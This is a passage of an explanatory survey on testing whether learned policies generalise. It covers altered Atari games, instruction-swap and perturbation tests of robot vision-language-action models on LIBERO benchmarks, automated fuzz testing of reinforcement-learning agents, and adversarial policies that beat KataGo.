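### Earlier tests on Breakout and Amidar

Researchers were altering games to test agents well before HackAtari. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on ordinary Breakout with A3C, an actor-critic method, and tested them on altered versions. They compared them with their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan:

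| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Giving A3C extra information about the objects helped in the raised-paddle and juggling versions but not in the other two. This fits the later finding that better perception solves only part of the problem.

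As a test of understanding, the experiment has two gaps. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so readers can't calculate how far its score fell. They also say that people have no trouble with such variations, but they did not test this. People would probably manage a slightly higher paddle, but juggling three balls may well be harder than playing ordinary Breakout.

Another of their tests changed only the arrangement of the bricks. In training, the bricks were placed at random, and six colours gave a point while two took one away. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned what the colours meant should have aimed for the good side. A3C showed no preference, and its average score was near zero. This test is easier to interpret because the colours and rules were familiar.

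Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted test situations by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent meets by following its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid in the game, but no sequence of actions from the usual start leads to them. An agent can't have memorised an unreachable state, so good performance there is stronger evidence of generalisation.

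They rebuilt Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, so they could alter its starting state. They produced off-policy states by letting the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by handing it a game that a person or another agent had begun. They produced unreachable states by moving or removing enemies, adding a line, filling in some lines before play began, or changing the player's starting position.

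In one example, filling in a single line reduced the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though this left less work to finish the level. When the researchers filled in lines or moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still. Its value estimates were also too high in off-policy and unreachable states, so a tester who relied on them would have missed the problem.

Witty and colleagues also found that the agent did worst in states whose last-layer activations were furthest from any in training. This makes unfamiliarity a more likely explanation than a specific shortcut, at least in Amidar. More varied experience also helped, as an agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward in the unreachable states. Longer training slightly reduced generalisation, which complicates the comparison in HackAtari, where some object-based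 agents were trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

Instead of recruiting people to check the difficulty, Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each altered version and compared its reward with that of the original agent on the original game:

| Alteration | Reward of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|
| One extra line | 94% |
| New starting place | 90% |
| Some lines already filled | 77% |
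| One enemy moved | 74% |
| Some enemies removed | 14% |

An agent of the same kind could learn to play well with some lines already filled, so difficulty does not explain why the original agent's performance collapsed on that version. The agent trained on a version without enemies did very badly, even though removing enemies should make the game safer. Apparently, a version that seems easier to people can be harder for a network.

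A tester can use both checks. Testing people shows whether the altered game is easy for someone who understands the original, and training a new agent shows whether that kind of network can play it at all. Neither check distinguishes a shortcut from a general weakness with unfamiliar input. To tell them apart, the tester can make a similarly large change to something the policy shouldn't need, as with the red bricks in Breakout. If the policy still plays well after that change but fails when the suspected cue changes, a shortcut is the more likely explanation, provided its input still contains everything it needs.

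## Testing whether robot policies follow their instructions

Unlike an Atari agent trained on a single game, a general-purpose robot policy can pursue many goals, and a written instruction specifies which one. A tester can therefore leave the scene as it was in training and change only the instruction. This avoids much of the difficulty with altered games, because the picture contains nothing unfamiliar.

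Many of these policies are vision-language-action models. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, describe OpenVLA, an open model that works roughly as follows:

1. Two image encoders turn the camera image into lists of numbers, and a small network converts these into a form that a language model can take as input.
2. A language model with about 7 billion parameters processes them together with the instruction.
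3. Instead of words, it outputs codes for the arm's next movement, with 256 possible values for each dimension of the movement.
4. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

OpenVLA's developers trained it on more than 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and people then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts several movements at once. Two other models, π0 and π0.5, generate movements with a separate, smaller network.

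Fine-tuning only requires the policy to reproduce the demonstrated movements. Suppose one scene always comes with "pick up the soup" and another with "pick up the butter". A policy could learn which movement goes with each scene without using the text. It would match the demonstrations as well as a policy that uses the instruction, and it would pass any test that pairs the same scenes with the same instructions.

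### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a benchmark from 2023 in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Its 40 standard tasks form four suites of ten. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it picks up a black bowl from a described place and puts it on a plate. In the Goal suite, the objects and layout stay the same but the goal changes, with tasks such as putting the bowl on the stove or opening a drawer. The Long suite has longer tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Testers usually run 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in total.

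Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write a task as

$$\tau = (\ell, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}, p_0, G)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{O}$ the objects, $\mathcal{E}$ the surroundings, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states and $G$ the condition for success. In the standard test, only $p_0$ differs from training, and the objects shift so little that a person can hardly see it. Many models score above 90%, but this can't show whether they would follow a different instruction.

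The Goal suite is a partial exception. Its ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that ignored the text would complete only about one in ten. Models that score above 90% there must be using the instruction, but they could be using it only as a label, with each of ten familiar sentences selecting one of ten learned movements.

### What each change can show

A tester can change one part of the task at a time:

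| Change | If success stays the same | If success falls |
|---|---|---|
| Give the target object a new look | The policy copes with the new look, or doesn't check what it grasps | It needs the familiar appearance |
| Move the target object | It can find the object, if the old movement would now miss | It repeats the old movement, or misjudges the new position |
| Change the arm's starting pose | It can reach the object from elsewhere | It can't adapt the learned movement, or the new view of the arm confuses it |
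| Move the camera | It can work out positions from the new view, or uses another camera | It misjudges where things are |
| Reword the instruction | It understands both wordings, or doesn't use the text | It depends on particular words |
| Leave the instruction blank | The scene alone tells it what to do | It uses the text, or the blank itself disrupts it |
| Name a different task in the same scene | It follows the instruction | It does the old task, or can't do the new one |

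The rewording test is the easiest of these to misread, because a policy that never uses the text can get a perfect score. A policy can pass the last test only by using the text. If it fails, the arm's path shows whether it carried out the old task or tried the new one and failed.

### Moved objects and new tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran three models for 50 episodes per task. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates were:

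| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects restyled | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Instruction reworded | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings replaced | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects moved | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

LIBERO-PRO's headline result, a fall from over 90% to 0.0%, applies only to the changes in the last two rows.

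The new tasks used only actions and objects from training, and a person would find it no harder to pick up the butter than the soup. The models also had the skill. π0.5 put the butter in the basket in 96% of episodes in the scene that training had paired with that instruction. Fei and colleagues changed the named object in a similar way. When they asked for butter in the soup scene, the arm put the soup in the basket. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the policy competently carried out the wrong task.

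The results with moved objects are harder to interpret, because the policy may have repeated its old movement or may have looked for the object and misjudged where it was. Zhou and colleagues compared the arm's paths after they moved the target, replaced it with something unrelated, or removed it. The paths were nearly identical. The arm reached for salad dressing even after it had been removed, so the policy was probably not looking for it. These comparisons illustrate single tasks, however, and don't show how common the behaviour is.

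π0.5 did better, so it probably doesn't just repeat movements. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once objects had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still had some success up to 0.4. But its average hides large differences between tasks. With moved objects in the Goal suite, it succeeded in at least 88% of episodes on four tasks and never on the other six. Perhaps the old movement needed only a small correction in those four.

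Zhou and colleagues also combined two instructions. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when asked to do one after the other. They interpret this failure as evidence that the policy reproduces learned patterns by rote. This test is weaker evidence than the others because a longer sequence gives the policy more chances to fail even if it understood the instruction.

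### Whether the policies ignore the text

LIBERO-PRO used mild rewordings, such as "grab" for "pick up". Fei and colleagues used a language model to write stranger ones. For example, it turned "push the plate to the front of the stove" into an instruction to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards the area for adjusting cooking heat. Across their ten models, such rewordings lowered success by 25 points on average, the second smallest drop among seven kinds of change.

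Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or make little use of the text. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because some rewordings replaced object names with descriptions. To test the other two, they left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Object suite hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx", and the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket.

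Fei and colleagues conclude from the tests with blank and swapped instructions that models tend to ignore instructions completely. That is probably too strong, because a policy that ignored the text could not do well in the Goal suite, where the scene does not reveal the task. Their results by suite also suggest that the text matters there. After rewording, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 99% of Object tasks but only 53% of Goal tasks, and seven of the ten models had their lowest score in the Goal suite.

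The blank-instruction results fit this less well. Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only in the Long suite, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. But a policy with no instruction shouldn't be able to tell which of the ten Goal tasks to do, unless small differences in the starting layouts reveal the task.

Another experiment shows that the text can strongly affect a policy even when the policy doesn't need it. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the original instruction and added distracting clauses. With one added clause, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its usual success and AVA-VLA kept 1.6%, while five other models kept between 60% and 73%. If OpenVLA-OFT ignored the text, the extra clause would have made no difference. But the clause may have disrupted the model by making the text unfamiliar, so this doesn't show that the model understood the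 text.

The label explanation fits these results better than the idea that the policy ignores the text entirely. The policy connects familiar sentences with familiar movements, and relies mostly on the picture when that is enough to identify the task. It may therefore fail on an unfamiliar request even if every word is familiar. Testers should use scenes that allow several tasks before drawing conclusions from a reworded or blank instruction.

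### Memorised movements or poor perception

Fei and colleagues changed seven things in all. They generated 2,000 altered tasks for each kind of change, or 14,000 in total. These are the results for three of the models:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
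| Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

They then removed the tasks that all or most of their models could solve, which left a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. A policy may therefore score lower on this benchmark than it would on a random sample of changes.

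They describe the results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, but some of the changes were larger than "modest" suggests. The camera could be moved up to twice as far away or 15° to 75° around the scene, although changes that only tilted or turned it were 2° to 10°. The arm's joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be up to about 29°.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores on the standard tests to rote memorisation of movements and layouts. That explains the failures with new tasks, but not those with a moved camera. When only the camera moves, the correct movement stays the same, so a policy that replayed a memorised movement regardless of the image would still succeed. The policies that failed must have been using the image and misreading it, and Fei and colleagues' example failures do show arms reaching for the wrong place.

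Two more results support this. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the external camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so moving the external camera doesn't affect its view. This probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT was much less affected by camera changes than the version without a wrist camera.

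Changing the arm's starting pose separates the explanations less well. If the policy outputs small steps relative to the arm's current position, replaying the old steps from a new pose would take the arm to the wrong place. But a policy that isn't replaying steps could also fail, because the arm looks different to the camera and the policy has to correct for a position that may not have appeared in training.

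Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The policies appear to have learned which movement goes with a familiar picture and to have some ability to correct that movement, but their perception fails when the camera view changes. The distinction matters when fixing a policy, because training on more varied views could improve its perception without teaching it to follow instructions.

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 episodes with varied cameras, lighting, textures, wordings, image noise and extra objects. The camera angles differed from the test angles by 5°. On the final benchmark, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. They didn't vary the starting pose in training, and success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

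The training episodes came from replaying the original movements in the altered scenes and keeping the successful replays. The policy therefore learned to produce the same movements from new views. Its high camera score is evidence of better perception but not of better instruction-following. In the Goal suite, its success rate with reworded instructions was still only 55%, compared with 48% before this training.

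Success under one change at a time can also be misleading about how a policy handles changes together. In a separate experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time when only the camera was moved and 39.1% when only the starting pose was changed. If the two effects multiplied, it would succeed about 22% of the time with both changes, but the measured rate was 19%.

### What newer policies can handle

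By October 2026, policies trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations had become more robust to changes in visual input. In *PAIR*, Feng, Sun and Li (2026) trained a policy to build an intermediate representation that resembles an encoding of the demonstrated movements. The policy scored 80.3% with new backgrounds and 75.1% with reworded instructions, but only 44.3% with a moved camera and 45.7% with a new starting pose.

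Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained policies to predict features of future camera images as well as movements. Their best policy scored 81.1% on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. In one comparison with the same architecture and data, a policy trained to predict these features scored 80.0%, while one trained to generate the future image scored 65.3%. So training on changes similar to those in the test isn't the only way to make a policy more robust. But LIBERO-Plus keeps each task's original goal, so even a perfect score would not show that a policy can follow a new instruction.

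LIBERO-MOR, from November 2026, has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, over 93,800 episodes. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, models kept 78% of their usual success rate when extra objects were on the table, but only 33% when a mask covered 10% to 40% of the image. They also did badly when the arm's reported position was noisy or its movements were delayed.

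Something other than the disturbances may have caused some of that loss. Even the mildest motion blur reduced π0.5's success rate by a third, and one model stayed at about 68% at all three strengths of blur. If weak and strong blur do equal damage, something else about the altered episodes may have lowered the scores.

The clearest progress on instructions comes from a different kind of policy. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in text before it answers. Given camera images, the model reasons and then outputs the next pose for the robot's hand, and a separate controller moves the arm there. They trained the model by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

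| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects moved | 20.8% | 57.5% |

Neither policy had trained on these changes. The reasoning model did worse than π0.5 on the original tasks but far better when the movement had to change. π0.5 still did better when only the wording or the look of the objects changed. The reasoning model also had no advantage on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the policy sees. It lost 12 points there, and π0.5 lost 11.

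Tang and colleagues took π0.5's results from earlier work, including Zhou and colleagues' tests, instead of running it again, but the gap of over 50 points is too large for this to matter much. They suggest that the gap may come from their model reasoning about the task rather than imitating demonstrations. This is plausible because the model's success on standard LIBERO fell to 21.9% when it reasoned only briefly. But the two policies also differ in their base model, training method and way of controlling the arm, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the gap.

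The reasoning model also completed some tasks that its training had not covered. Before training on the Long suite, it completed 39.0% of the suite's episodes, compared with 0.4% for the model it started from. General-purpose models can now operate the arm through the same interface. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6% on standard LIBERO at its highest reasoning setting.

### Trials on physical robots

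Tang and colleagues also tried their model on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled in training. After further training on two simulated tasks, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the model they had started from succeeded in none. In 20 trials, the instruction was to lift a named object by 10 cm. In the other ten, the robot had to push three blocks into a row with a set square. With so few trials, the model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

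These trials are good evidence that skills learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot, but weaker evidence that the model follows instructions, because the final model had practised both kinds of task in simulation. In a separate demonstration, it had to choose a reagent to test whether a solution was alkaline. It picked phenolphthalein rather than iodine or ethanol, although it had no such task in training. It had to work out which object the instruction called for, but it first needed a detailed description of the robot and the task.

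Feng and colleagues report that their method raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate on seven real tasks from 51.4% to 65.0%. An average like this has the same weakness as a standard LIBERO score, because a policy can succeed by recognising the scene without following the instruction.

Swapping the instruction would be a more direct test, and it is easy to do on a physical robot because nobody has to move the camera or rearrange the table. The tester lays out the soup and the butter as in the soup demonstrations, asks for the butter, and records which one the arm reaches for. If it reaches for the soup, the tester also asks for the butter in a scene where the policy learned to fetch it. If the arm succeeds there, the policy can recognise and grasp butter, and the more likely fault is that the familiar scene influenced the policy more than the instruction did.

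## Searching automatically for situations in which a policy fails

Swapping an instruction or moving a coin tests for a weakness that somebody already suspects. A program can find weaknesses that nobody has thought of by generating situations, running the policy in them and keeping those in which the policy fails. The simplest version picks situations at random, but it needs many trials if failures are rare.

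### Why random trials miss rare failures

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ random episodes is $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about $3/p$ episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company that decides one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its self-driving car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of that, the company would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles, and the formula gives about 300 million miles for 95% confidence.

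Random testing can also miss rare failures in simulation. One policy, trained for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid standing, still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than were used to train the policy.

### Learning from weaker agents where the failures are

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict how likely the policy is to fail from a given starting situation. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples. But earlier versions of it failed much more often, and the researchers already had those episodes from training. The predictor learned from them, with the stage of training as an extra input. The search then works as follows:

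1. Draw many starting situations at random, without running the policy.
2. Run the policy only in the situation with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Repeat with a new draw until the policy fails.

This saves time because scoring a situation takes far less computation than playing out an episode. The researchers tested five agents on each task, and these are the median numbers of episodes before the first failure:

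| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the median agent, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 with the humanoid. Replaying the situations that had caused falls in training took about 10,000 episodes with the humanoid, so the predictor had done more than memorise those situations.

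The predicted probabilities can be far too high or too low as long as they rank the situations correctly. The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. That seems reasonable for falls and collisions but more doubtful for a proxy goal. An early agent that wanders at random may sometimes reach a coin on its left, while the finished agent has learned to go right and never does.

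The predictor can also help estimate how often a policy fails. Suppose one starting situation in 1,000 is icy, and the policy crashes in 10% of icy episodes and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random episodes would probably show no crash. If the tester makes half of the episodes icy, about 50 of the 1,000 will end in a crash. Ice is 500 times as common in this test as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimated failure rate is then (50 × 1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. On average, this weighting gives the right answer as long as the tester sometimes samples every kind of situation in which the policy can fail.

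### The search loop in MDPFuzz

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is an older technique for finding faults in ordinary software. A program repeatedly makes small changes to an input and checks whether the software crashes. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this to policies. Here, a crash is any failure the tester defines, such as a walking robot falling over. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe the algorithm in roughly these steps:

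1. Draw starting states at random to form a pool. Run the policy from each state and from a slightly altered copy. The difference between the two returns is the state's sensitivity.
2. Pick a state from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three states have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the program picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.
3. Alter the state slightly and run the policy from there.
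4. If the policy crashes, save the altered state as a failure.
5. If it doesn't crash, add the altered state to the pool if the return was lower than before the alteration or the path was unfamiliar.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

A falling return serves as a sign of danger, so the search moves gradually towards situations the policy handles badly. To measure how familiar a path is, MDPFuzz calculates

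$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

where $M$ is the number of states in the path. Two statistical models estimate the densities $p$ from earlier paths. Each fraction reflects how typical it is for one state to follow another, and a low $d$ means that the path is new.

Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most values of $d$ were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold for "new" made little difference. A product of so many factors tends to be very small or very large. With 300 factors, it is about $10^{-14}$ if each is 0.9 and about $10^{12}$ if each is 1.1.

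Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more faults with the novelty measure than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb later found serious errors in the code. In one task, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of their initial states. In another, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing. After Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected the code, the version without the novelty measure found more faults in three of the four tasks.

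They then rewrote both versions from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. Both versions beat random testing on six of them. The version without the novelty measure found at least as many faults as the full version on every task, with 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. Calculating novelty more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is slow.

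All three methods did equally well on the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, where the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked four million starting states and found that the failures clustered in certain regions, which should have given the guided searches an advantage. This is only one task, but it suggests that guided search may help least when failures are rare.

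### Changing the novelty measure or the simulator

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which keeps the same loop but measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states the policy visits. The second network's error is small for familiar kinds of state and large for new ones, so the average error along a path shows how new the path is. CureFuzz then favours starting states that seem likely to lead to new paths or to crashes.

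Many simulators offer no way to set the starting state. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that wraps the two functions most simulators share, one that starts an episode and one that advances it by a step. A tester can then set the starting position, change the gravity or add noise to what the agent observes, and use any search method to choose the values.

A search can only find failures that depend on something it can alter, such as the position of the coin in the corridor.

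### What the 2026 comparison found

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five search methods 12 hours each on three tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The third task was driving in CARLA. For MDPFuzz, they used an updated version because of the replication's findings. The average numbers of crashes over five runs were:

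| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz (searches for varied failures) | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model (generates situations with a diffusion model) | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz (stops runs that resemble earlier ones) | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing beat four of the five search methods on the two simpler tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed, which may explain why it beat the slower methods. But it beat random testing, which ran more episodes on all three tasks, because a larger share of its episodes ended in a crash (3.3% compared with 1.8% in BipedalWalker, and 15.2% compared with 6.6% in CARLA). Its CARLA results varied a lot between runs, so the size of its lead there is uncertain.

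He, Yang and colleagues reported that CureFuzz clearly outperformed earlier methods, but here it found fewer crashes than random testing on every task. Kang and colleagues explain that CureFuzz discards starting states too readily and ran out of them early on the two simpler tasks. In BipedalWalker, it began with 1,000 starting states and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, so it may have dropped each state after one crash.

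The totals are a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a policy has, because two crashes count separately if their starting states or paths differ at all. Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped crashes with similar paths. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes formed two groups. Random testing found fewer crashes, but they formed about six groups, and G-Model's formed about ten. Different methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting states. A tester who wants to know what is wrong with a policy should probably run several methods and look at an example from each group.

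### Deciding whether a failure was avoidable

The hardest part of an automatic search is the test oracle, which decides whether the policy has failed, because a crash is not necessarily the policy's fault. A program that can place cars anywhere will eventually put a stationary one just in front of the policy's fast-moving car, where no driver could avoid it. Searching for dangerous situations makes this problem worse, because situations where a crash is unavoidable score highly.

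*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) treats a state as revealing a fault if the policy does worse from there than it could have done. Deciding this in general is as hard as finding the best possible behaviour, and a tester who could do that would have little need for a learned policy. Practical oracles are therefore designed to detect only some avoidable failures.

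*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) looks for situations in which a policy fails even though it succeeds in a harder version of the same situation. Suppose a driving policy steers safely between two parked cars, but when the program removes one of them, the policy hits the other. The policy could have avoided this crash by steering as it did before. The method found avoidable failures in three simple video games, using easier versions in which obstacles were easier to avoid.

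This comparison is stricter than the one in HackAtari, where a game was judged easier because people scored better on it. Here, anything that works in the harder version must also work in the easier one. The evidence is still weaker if the policy may have succeeded in the harder version by luck. The method also misses any fault that makes the policy fail in both versions. Eniser and colleagues relied on people to design the easier versions, but Eisenhut and colleagues show how to generate suitable pairs automatically for planning problems.

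Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same starting state. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, "go right" fails but "go to the coin" succeeds, so the failure was avoidable.

This oracle discards any case in which both policies fail, even though a better policy might have succeeded. This is a serious weakness when the tester is looking for proxy goals. For example, two policies trained with the coin always in cell 5 may both have learned to go right. Both would then fail when the coin is in cell 1, and the oracle would discard the case that reveals the problem. A policy with different training, or a simple hand-written one, would be a better comparison.

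**Comparing the policy with itself.** Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs are related as they should be, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives an example from image recognition, where it is hardly possible to define a cat completely, but a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. In the corridor, the tester can put the agent in cell 3 and move the coin from cell 5 to cell 1. The two situations are mirror images, so the policy should reverse its step. The "Go right" policy steps right in both, and a program can detect this failure without knowing which step is correct.

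Gross and colleagues point out that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a policy that always walked away from the coin would pass the mirror test.

Researchers have used the same idea on more complicated systems. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who generated rainy and snowy versions of driving images and looked for inconsistent behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applied five such relations to five robot models in more than 11,000 simulated runs. It concludes that the relations complement checks of whether the robot completed its task, because they assess how it did so.

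### A challenger trained on the policy's own record

A comparison policy can also be made from the test results. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents DELTA, which first uses CureFuzz to look for crashes and records everything the policy does. It then trains a second policy, the challenger, on these recordings alone. It runs both policies from the same starting states and reports a fault wherever the challenger earns more reward. The search favours starting states where the challenger earns more, where the two policies behave differently, or where the path is new.

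In two-hour searches on five simulated control tasks, the best kind of challenger revealed an average of 2,518 faults per task. DELTA found about 50% more faults than earlier search methods that used the same challenger, so guiding the search by the difference in reward works better than guiding it by crashes.

But many of these faults are probably trivial, because DELTA counted any difference in reward as a fault. In MountainCar, each step reduces the reward by 1, so DELTA reports a fault if the challenger gets up the hill in 128 steps and the original policy takes 130. It reported 3,752 faults in MountainCar, but when the researchers grouped the policy's paths by similarity, they found only three or four patterns of behaviour.

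He, Shi and colleagues also argue that the original policy must be close to the best possible if the challenger can't do better, which seems too strong. A record of the "go right" policy contains no steps to the left, and their best training method keeps the challenger close to the recorded actions. The challenger would therefore probably go right too, so DELTA would report no fault even when the coin was in cell 1.

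They also used the challenger's better episodes to retrain the original policies. On a simulated walking robot, failures in the situations that had caused them before fell from about 252 to 6. But when CureFuzz searched again, it found 105 failures in other situations, so retesting only the known cases would have made the repair look much better than it was.

Repairing a policy can make it worse. When Kang and colleagues retrained a BipedalWalker policy on the crashes CureFuzz had found, random testing found 48% more crashes than before retraining.

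### Slips of control and gaps in understanding

Most of the failures in these studies matter for safety, but they are evidence of imprecise movement rather than of a misunderstood task. Kang and colleagues examined some of BipedalWalker's crashes and found that in one group the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, while in another it lost its balance and fell backwards. Nothing about these falls suggests that the robot was pursuing the wrong goal. The same is true of a car that hits the wall on a difficult bend, or one that gets up a hill two steps late.

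Other faults are harder to classify. In one of Mazouni and Gotlieb's tasks, a taxi has to collect a passenger and take them to their destination, and one fault they counted was trying to drop off a passenger when the taxi was empty. The policy may not take account of whether anyone is on board, which would be a gap in understanding, or it may have had too little training in that part of the map. A tester could check by moving the passenger and the destination. A gap in understanding is more likely if the policy makes the mistake all over the map whenever the taxi is empty, while too little training is the better explanation if the mistake occurs only in a few squares.

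A search for crashes can also miss a proxy goal, because a policy that pursues the wrong goal competently may never crash. The CoinRun agent avoids the monsters, runs past the coin and reaches the end of the level unharmed. An automatic search can find this failure only if it can move the coin and its oracle counts not collecting the coin as a failure. The designers therefore still have to specify the intended goal, but they don't have to guess which situation will reveal the problem.

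### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

So far, the search has mostly changed how an episode begins, but it can also act throughout the episode. In Du and Driggs-Campbell's motorway tests, for example, a search program chose the manoeuvres of the eight nearest cars. In a two-player game, the tester can train an opponent solely to beat one particular policy.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched automatically for situations in which KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person, fails. The adversarial policies they found won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by tricking it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Blunders are avoidable by definition, so there is little doubt that KataGo's policy was at fault.

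In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so beginners learn early to judge whether a group is in danger. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and fails to defend it as the opponent surrounds it.

The attack on KataGo is much stronger evidence of a gap in understanding than an occasional fall. It works in nearly every game, and without further training it also worked on other superhuman Go programs. Human experts can learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. A quirk of one network would probably not have all these properties. KataGo could still become superhuman because ordinary strong players, including the copies of itself it trains against, presumably rarely steer the game into the positions the attack exploits.

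Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. Those versions may have learned to recognise particular attacking positions without learning the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

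## Why passed tests may not hold when conditions change

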